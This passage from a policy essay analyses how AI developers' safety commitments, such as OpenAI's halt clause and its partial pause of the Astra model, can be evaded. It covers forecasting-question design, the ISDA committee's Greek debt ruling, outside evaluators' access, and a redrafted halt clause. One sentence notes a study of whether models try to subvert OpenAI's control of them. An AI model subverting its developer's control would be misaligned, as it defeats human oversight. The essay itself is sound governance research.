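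The ambiguity also affects forecasts about commitments. If A expects the resolver to count a partial pause as a halt, giving "other" only 5 percent could be a sound judgment about the resolver rather than a failure of imagination. Observers can't tell which it is unless the question specifies how a partial pause will be resolved. Experienced forecasters who get regular feedback are also very different from students thinking about car engines, so the size of the error may well differ.

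### Why notable cases cannot supply a base rate

Forecasters usually start from a base rate, which here would be the share of fired triggers that lead to an unlisted option. Syria, Egypt, Libya, TikTok and Astra can't supply one, because they are useful examples precisely because the actor did something unlisted. The share among them is close to 100 percent, whatever it is elsewhere. People have little to write about when a developer crosses a threshold and installs the promised filter on time.

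A collection of well-known cases can greatly overstate how often actors take unlisted options. Suppose triggers have fired 1,000 times, and actors took an unlisted option in 100 of those cases. If 50 of those 100 become well known, but only 9 of the other 900 do, someone who studies the well-known cases will put the rate at 85 percent (50 of 59) when it is really 10 percent. A collection can also miss unlisted options, because small, deniable departures may never come to light.

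A sound estimate of how often actors depart from the written response would require listing commitments before knowing their outcomes, then checking every one whose trigger fired. Corporate loans are the closest comparison, since borrowers have breached covenants thousands of times and lenders usually waive or renegotiate the breach. But lenders have the right to do that, and nobody holds an equivalent right under a voluntary safety policy. The loan figures show that such departures can be routine, but they don't provide a rate for AI developers.

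In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) put the historical annulment rate across all Metaculus questions at about 8 percent. They estimated a rate of about 4 percent for questions that their own AI system wrote, with a range of roughly 1 to 8 percent, based on 3 failures in a sample of 100.

About 8 percent is a fair guess at how often a forecasting question of any kind will fail to resolve, but a poor guess at how often a developer will do something its policy doesn't mention. All three failures in the sample came from missing data, in one case because a US government shutdown had stopped its collection. Most unlisted options never lead to an annulment, because a yes-or-no question about whether a developer will halt resolves No if the developer does something else. The rate also covers questions about hurricanes,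 share prices and elections, where nobody can avoid a commitment by choosing an unlisted option.

Without a base rate, a forecaster can still estimate the chance of an unlisted outcome by adding up the ways it could happen. An actor can change the timing, the finding, the response, the text or the parties. If each change independently had a 5 percent chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. As the students' estimates of unnatural deaths show, such a sum can easily come out too high, so it makes sense to also estimate the chance of any unlisted outcome directly and choose a figure between the two. For a question that lists only a full halt and no change, about a company with strong reasons to avoid both, B's 30 percent is easier to defend than A's 5, though nobody has the data to say whether 15 or 40 would be better still.

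### Writing better questions

The simplest remedy is to include a residual outcome and say which acts belong in it. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* tell writers to imagine cases on the edge of the criteria, provide fall-back rules, and consider how the criteria would apply if something unexpected happened. Writers should also imagine handing the question to a clairvoyant, who ought to be able to say whether the outcome occurred without asking what the words mean. "Will the developer halt?" fails this test, but "Will the developer announce that it has stopped every training run of the model for at least 14 days?" comes much closer to passing.

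Each detail added to a question's wording can separate the question from what people want to know. For example, if a question sets a minimum length for a pause, a developer could stop every run for 13 days and fall just short of it. Metaculus also normally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve. That is enough time for most questions, and the human expert who checked Bosse and colleagues' sample needed 13 minutes on average. But deciding how much of Astra's development had stopped would take far longer, so that question would need a Resolution Council or a similar exception.

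Automated resolvers are unlikely to fill the gap yet. Bosse and colleagues used AI agents to resolve 1,499 questions, and the agents built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro would have annulled none of them. With a different model breaking ties, the system annulled five. In the sample that a human expert checked, it annulled only one of the three questions that deserved annulment. An AI resolver that rarely annuls questions would probably resolve a partial pause as "halt" or "continue", which favours forecasters like A.

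Several narrow questions can work better than one broad one. Instead of "halt or continue", a platform could ask whether the developer will announce a pause in any training run, whether it will release the model within 60 days, and whether it will publish a new version of its policy. An unlisted option then appears as an unusual combination of answers, and forecasters are scored on each part. Tversky and Koehler found that people's estimates for the parts of an event add up to more than their estimate for the whole, but that the gap is smaller when they think in frequencies. It may therefore be better to ask how many of 100 such developers would take an unlisted option than to ask for the probability that one will.

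The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, has developed a method for choosing which questions to ask. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (people with an exceptional forecasting record) about the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Each interviewee named earlier events that would change their estimate and said by how much. These events form a tree in which each event raises or lowers the probability of the next. The researchers turned the events into 75 precise questions.

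To measure how informative the questions were, they had eight superforecasters estimate how likely each event was and how far it would move their forecast of extinction. A question is informative, or has a high value of information, if its answer is uncertain and likely to change the forecast. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. But the best question from the interviews was expected to remove only about 6 percent of the uncertainty about extinction, compared with 0.3 percent for the best of the popular ones.

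Part of this method would help directly with unlisted options. Before settling on a wording, the question writers looked for events that would wrongly count as a Yes or a No. Doing the same for "Will the developer halt?" would probably have turned up a partial pause. The method also shows which distinctions matter. If forecasters would expect the same later harm after a partial pause as after a full one, the resolver can safely treat them alike. Otherwise, the partial pause needs its own answer.

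But conditional trees can also inherit the neglect of the residual. The interviewers looked for events that the interviewee considered at least 10 percent likely, so they would have left out an option that someone put at 5 percent. The measure of information has the same weakness. Suppose forecasters A and B agree that the chance of a serious accident is 10 percent if the developer gives a listed response and 30 percent if it does something else. Learning whether the developer did something else will move a forecaster's estimate by an average of 40p(1 − p) percentage points, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to something else. That is 1.9 points for A, who puts p at 0.05, and 8.4 points for B, who puts it at 0.30. A will therefore see little reason to ask about unlisted options because A has underrated them.

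The evidence for the method is also thin. Only eight people rated most of the questions, they spent a minute or less on some forecasts, and the main outcome won't be known this century. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and say the interviews and question writing were very labour-intensive. *All Forecasting Is Conditional Forecasting* adds that people who disagree often think in different terms, so asking them how one event affects another may miss the source of the disagreement.

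Careful wording can't make up for facts that the actor doesn't disclose. OpenAI never published the dates of its two-week pause in training or a list of the Astra work it stopped, so a question about how many days the company paused might have resolved as Ambiguous. A question about whether it would release Astra within 60 days of its August notice would have resolved as Yes on 3 September, however people interpreted the pause.

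## Drafting commitments that cover unlisted options

A forecast question can include "anything else" as an answer. A commitment can also specify what must happen if the actor chooses an unlisted option.

### A default response and a stated purpose

A default response applies whenever the actor does something the text doesn't name. For example, OpenAI could have promised to get an outside body's approval for any response to Critical capability other than a complete halt, and to stop development until the approval came. Such a rule is meant to cover substitutes and half-measures, like the aid Obama sent to Syrian rebels or OpenAI's selective pause.

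The default also delays useful alternatives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each evasion it prevents would have done 20 units of harm and that each delay of a useful alternative does 12. If a share e of the proposed alternatives are evasions, the default is worth having when 20e exceeds 12(1 − e), which happens when e is above 37.5 percent. If faster approval reduces the harm from each delay to 5 units, the threshold falls to 20 percent.

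A default fails if the actor can pass off what it did as a listed response. Altman described OpenAI's partial pause as the action the company had always promised. The drafter therefore has to define "halt" precisely enough that a partial halt clearly doesn't qualify.

A stated purpose helps when an actor follows a commitment's wording but defeats its point, such as by installing a filter that any patient user can get around. It also helps when someone reads a trigger narrowly, as Koh did with "hostilities". But it makes the commitment less predictable, since careful readers can disagree about what serves the purpose. An actor that did less than it promised can also claim to have served the purpose better. A one-way rule prevents this by allowing the purpose to be used to clarify wording or add to a duty, but never to reduce one. Under that rule, the developer that gave its model only to vetted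 laboratories could not use the purpose as an excuse, but it could ask for approval under the default.

### A deadline for the finding

American officials declined to decide whether a coup had taken place in Egypt. A deadline for deciding whether a trigger has fired blocks this tactic, but it needs a default, such as counting the trigger as fired if nobody has ruled within 30 days. Without a default, the deadline can simply pass, as deadlines did in the EU's deficit procedure.

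Deadlines can force people to decide before the evidence is in. A laboratory trial may take months, so a tester may still not know after 30 days. The commitment should allow "don't know yet" as an answer and attach a response to it, as Anthropic did in its rule for ASL-3. Otherwise the deadline pushes an unsure tester towards answering "no" because it is convenient.

A deadline also does little if the committed party makes the finding. OpenAI's leaders appoint the members of the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results. Under OpenAI's framework, the group cannot "filibuster", because the leaders can decide without it. The board can reverse the leaders' decisions, but it is also part of OpenAI. Traders in credit derivatives have long left such findings to a committee outside the company or government whose debt is in question.

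### The committee that ruled on Greece

A credit default swap works like insurance on a bond. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller pays out if a "credit event" occurs. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the industry's trade body, set up regional committees to decide whether one has occurred. ISDA (2011) described the committee responsible for Greece as ten dealers, chosen by trading volume, and five investors, chosen at random from a pool of larger firms. Anyone with a swap could submit a question, but a committee member had to accept it. The committee considered public evidence and published each member's vote. It could only apply the contract's definitions, not decide what would be good policy.

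Under those definitions, a restructuring counted as a credit event if a government in worsening financial health cut or delayed its payments, or ranked a debt behind others. The change also had to bind every holder of the debt.

European officials tried to keep Greece's restructuring outside that definition. Some of them, including the former European Central Bank president Jean-Claude Trichet, feared that a payout would encourage traders to bet against weak countries, according to Treasury & Risk (2012). In July 2011, banks and other investors offered to exchange their Greek bonds for new ones on terms easier for Greece. ISDA expected no payout because the offer was expressly voluntary. It said that a voluntary exchange and a forced change might be economically the same but were legally different.

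In practice, many holders of Greek bonds had little choice about joining the debt exchange. Zettelmeyer, Trebesch and Gulati (2013), in *The Greek Debt Restructuring*, quote the head of Commerzbank, who called the participation of large European banks "as voluntary as a confession during the Spanish inquisition". But governments and regulators could not pressure every investor this way. A bond worth €14.4 billion was due on 20 March 2012, and its holders could hope for full repayment if they refused the exchange while everyone else accepted.

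On 23 February, the Greek parliament therefore gave up on a purely voluntary exchange. About 86 percent of the eligible debt was government bonds under Greek law. These bonds had no collective action clauses, which let a majority of holders bind the rest, so parliament added them retroactively. If holders of at least half the debt by value voted, and holders of two-thirds of the value voted accepted, the exchange would bind all holders of these bonds.

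Investors then asked the committee two questions. In the first, posted by the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees (2012), they argued that the new law was already a restructuring. The European Central Bank and national central banks had been allowed to swap their bonds for ones that would escape the losses, which arguably ranked other bondholders behind them. The second, as GlobalCapital's *One Year Ago* summarises it, was whether private agreements between Greece and bondholders amounted to a restructuring. On 1 March the committee answered no to both, but added that the situation was still evolving and that anyone could ask again.

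Holders of 82.5 percent of the €177.3 billion in Greek-law bonds accepted the exchange. Greece then used the new clauses to bind the rest, who held about €31 billion. On 9 March the committee ruled unanimously that a credit event had occurred, because Greece had reduced the payment rights of all holders (ISDA 2012). The law firm Reed Smith (2012) explained that using the clauses made the loss involuntary. An auction to set the size of the payouts followed on 19 March, according to ISDA.

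The two answers are consistent because nobody had lost anything against their will until Greece used the clauses. Greece and its lenders designed the exchange, but they could not decide what it counted as or stop anyone from asking. The committee answered within days, and its first "no" didn't prevent a later "yes". The coup finding on Egypt had none of these features.

The committee's literal approach is harder to defend. Zettelmeyer and colleagues estimate that the exchange cost bondholders 59 to 65 percent of the present value of their bonds, yet the swaps would have paid nothing if enough bondholders had volunteered for it. ISDA replied that anyone who refused a voluntary exchange would keep both the old bond and the swap. That reply works well for a hedge fund but poorly for a bank whose regulator wanted it to accept. Gelpern and Gulati (2012), in *CDS Zombies*, argue that swaps on government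 debt had a limited and uncertain economic function after Greece, partly because ISDA insisted on the literal text. A purpose clause would have helped, but it would also have made thousands of identical contracts less predictable.

The committee's members also had a stake in the outcome. Deutsche Bank, which held an estimated €1.6 billion of Greek bonds, sat on the committee and belonged to the group that negotiated the exchange for the creditors. The unanimous vote makes bias less of a worry in this case, but a drafter of AI commitments should not copy the arrangement.

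A correct finding also doesn't guarantee that the response works. To settle a swap, traders need a bond to deliver or to price. Greece had replaced its old bonds with a package of new assets, some of which the contract didn't accept. Nobody had drafted for this, and the gap was noticed only in the crisis. ISDA's 2014 definitions let traders deliver the whole package, as Ropes & Gray (2014) explain.

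### What outside evaluators can see and publish

The credit committee could work from public evidence because Greece had to announce its exchange. An outside body that rules on an AI model needs access to the developer's systems and staff. Until recently, this access came with strict limits. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

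Both leading developers promised more that autumn. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff would have nearly the same access as its own employees. They get company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as colleagues. METR publishes its own conclusions. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can redact information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

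Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, each with an agreed scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its people will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert OpenAI's control of them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says it has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo may also explain publicly what limited its work.

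| | Credit committee, 2012 | METR at Anthropic, 2026 | Assessors at OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Public information | Internal information, with employee-like access | Internal information within an agreed scope |
| Publication | The ruling and every member's vote | Its own reports, with narrow redactions and no veto | Their own reports, with redactions and possible delays |
| Effect of a finding | Binds everyone who uses the standard contract | No announced power over Anthropic's decisions | No announced power over OpenAI's decisions |

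NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the pledge, but is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners when nobody was forcing it to act.

METR's position at Anthropic is stronger, chiefly because it can publicly dispute a redaction. But neither company has said that an evaluator's finding would settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. A developer could learn from its evaluators that a model may be dangerous and still decline to make that finding itself. The evaluators would make this embarrassing, which is useful,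 but a commitment can go further by making the evaluator's finding the trigger.

The evaluator would need expensive experts, and every person with access to a model's secrets is another security risk. The evaluator may also depend on the developer for income or future access. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially. A drafter can also give the evaluator a fixed term, so that the developer can't dismiss it after an unwelcome finding.

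### Amendments and explanations

A bar on amendments while a trigger is pending stops the actor from changing the text just as it starts to matter. Anthropic made such a change to its threshold for automated research. OpenAI's framework, which the company calls a "living document", has no such bar. Proposed changes go through the same process as other decisions, so the chief executive has the final say on both a model's release and the rules for releasing it.

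The bar on changes keeps mistakes in force longer, so it should cover only changes that loosen the commitment. A developer that discovers a weakness in its safeguards should be able to tighten them the same day. The bar can fail if the developer controls when a trigger counts as pending. OpenAI's framework already sets "indicative thresholds", which are test scores fixed in advance to show that a model may have reached a capability level. A drafter could start the bar on the day a model passes one of these thresholds.

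A duty to explain publicly applies to every kind of unlisted option, although it doesn't stop the actor from taking one. It makes observers more likely to recognise a breach, which makes ambiguous conduct less attractive. Explaining takes little effort, although some details could help criminals or rivals. The main danger is an uninformative explanation, such as OpenAI's statement that "a significant number" of workloads remained paused. The commitment should specify what the explanation must contain, including what the actor stopped, what it continued, which part of the commitment it departed from and why.

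### What the law adds

Several of these devices are now law in a weak form. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers that build the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and comply with it. It also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. If a developer materially changes its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company covered by these duties.

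New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law, but its duties don't begin until 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way for developers to show they comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs the code must send the EU's AI Office any update to its framework within five business days, with a record of what changed and why. It also promises to go ahead with developing or releasing a model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

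Under California's SB 53, a developer can largely free itself from a promise to pause by amending its framework. The law lists topics that a framework must cover, including how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, but pausing isn't one of them. The developer must publish the change and a justification by the deadline. The amendment doesn't excuse an earlier violation, and a dishonest justification could itself be a violation.

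If OpenAI had dropped its halt clause on 7 August 2026, when it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, it could have taken the full 30 days and published the change on 6 September, three days after releasing the model. A court might well hold that the old text applied until publication, but the public would have learned of the change too late to object before the release.

Under the EU's code, a developer cannot as easily escape a commitment by amending its framework, because it must still judge the risks acceptable whatever the framework says about pausing. But the developer also proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so much depends on how strongly the AI Office challenges them.

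A developer can also keep its legal duties and its public promises in separate documents. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory obligations, alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. If a promise appears only in the voluntary policy, a regulator may have trouble enforcing it under a law that covers the compliance framework. A drafter who wants a promise to have legal force should put it in the compliance framework.

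California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, probably won't settle whether a developer may escape a commitment by amending it. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. That allegation concerns OpenAI's conduct in July, when its 2025 framework was in force, and OpenAI has not replaced the framework since. The suit might matter indirectly if the court treats a company's published promises as evidence of the precautions it should have taken. The watchdog complaint of February 2026 was more relevant to the question, because it alleged that OpenAI had breached its own commitments.

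### OpenAI's halt clause, redrafted

OpenAI promised that if a model had Critical hacking ability, it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security standards. A version of this promise that uses all of these devices might read as follows, where "the assessor" means an outside body with a fixed term and full access.

1. This clause covers a model from the day it passes an indicative threshold for Critical capability, the day OpenAI misses a scheduled test for it, or the day OpenAI or the assessor cannot rule it out, whichever comes first.
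2. Within 24 hours, OpenAI stops training and using the model, and stops training any model it expects to be more capable. It may continue only the safety work listed in an annex, in environments the assessor has approved. It does not release the model.
3. Within 30 days, the assessor publishes a finding of "Critical", "not Critical" or "uncertain". Silence counts as "uncertain".
4. The halt ends when the assessor finds that the model is not Critical, or that OpenAI has met a published standard for Critical models.
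5. If OpenAI prefers a response that this clause does not list, the halt continues until the assessor approves it.
6. The purpose of this clause is to prevent severe harm during and after development. It settles unclear wording but never reduces a duty.
7. A change that loosens this clause takes effect 90 days after publication and never applies to a model already covered.
8. OpenAI gives the model's weights only to affiliates and partners that have accepted this clause.
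9. The board's safety committee may lift the halt for 30 days at a time if halting would increase the risk of severe harm. OpenAI first notifies the government and publishes its reasons and the assessor's opinion.
10. Within three days of stopping, resuming or changing any work on the model, OpenAI publishes a list of what has stopped and what continues, which the assessor has checked.

| What OpenAI might try | Relevant parts | Result |
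|---|---|---|
| Timing: promise to stop later | 2 | An open breach after 24 hours |
| Finding: skip the test or leave the result undecided | 1 and 3 | The halt begins anyway and continues |
| Response: pause only some of the work | 2 and 5 | Allowed for listed safety work, or with approval |
| Text: rewrite the framework | 7 | No effect on this model |
| Parties: move the model to a partner | 8 | The partner must accept the same clause |

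Given the events of August 2026, the halt would have begun by 8 August, and the assessor's finding would have been due on 6 September. OpenAI could not have restarted its largest training run on 28 August or released Astra on 3 September unless the assessor had already confirmed that the safeguards met a published standard. If the assessor had taken all 30 days to confirm this, Astra would have been released three days later than it was. Other training, including work on stronger models, would have been interrupted for longer.

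The redraft still has weak points. OpenAI would set the indicative thresholds and could set them too high, so the assessor should approve them before training starts. The assessor also has to know that a model exists, which is a reason to give it a list of every large training run. OpenAI could also abandon the whole framework. Drafting can't prevent that, but it can leave the company few options other than complying or committing a breach that everyone can recognise.

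### When a rigid commitment forces a bad action

Karnofsky objects that a commitment written years in advance can force a company to do something harmful or pointless, such as pausing alone while less careful rivals take the lead. The company may also have to spend scarce effort on the safeguards it once promised instead of the ones that would now help most.

Painter, METR's policy director, describes a similar problem in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (2025). A developer may believe that dangerous models are already widely available and that holding back would increase the risk. In one of his examples, a company might have to take its entire team of 30 off research to build the required security. METR's early proposals therefore included an escape clause that let a developer continue if it notified the authorities, pressed for state intervention, and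 told employees and the public that the danger was now real. Painter thinks drafters still have to settle what would count as pressing for intervention and how much to tell the public.

The duty to explain easily withstands Karnofsky's objection because it never forces a company to stop or continue anything. A deadline that allows "uncertain" as an answer also withstands it. An outside finding can still be used to establish facts, though he worries about a developer being stuck with an unreasonable reviewer. The developer could have the right to publish a rebuttal and ask a second body for a quick review while the halt stays in place.

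A one-way purpose clause works less well when the response the text literally requires would cause harm, because the company can't use the purpose to avoid that response. Letting the purpose override the text would fix this, but it would also give every company that wants to evade its commitment an argument for doing so. An emergency exception handles such cases better because it has conditions and someone has to sign it.

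His objection applies most strongly to the default response and the bar on amendments, since both hold the actor to an old decision in circumstances nobody foresaw. They are defensible only if they are short and someone can lift them. A 90-day delay is easier to defend than Kydland and Prescott's two years, but it is still a long time when a rival can release a stronger model within weeks.

Part 9 of the redraft is meant for that situation, but it is the easiest part to abuse. The directors who would use it have a duty to the company, and a competitive threat can easily look to them like an increased risk of severe harm. Rosendorff and Milner's work on trade suggests attaching a moderate penalty to each use. An AI developer could pay into a fund for independent safety research, with the amount rising at each 30-day renewal. Karnofsky might object that a company acting responsibly should not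 have to pay for doing so. But the payment would leave the company free to continue, and the people who bear the added risk would get something in return.
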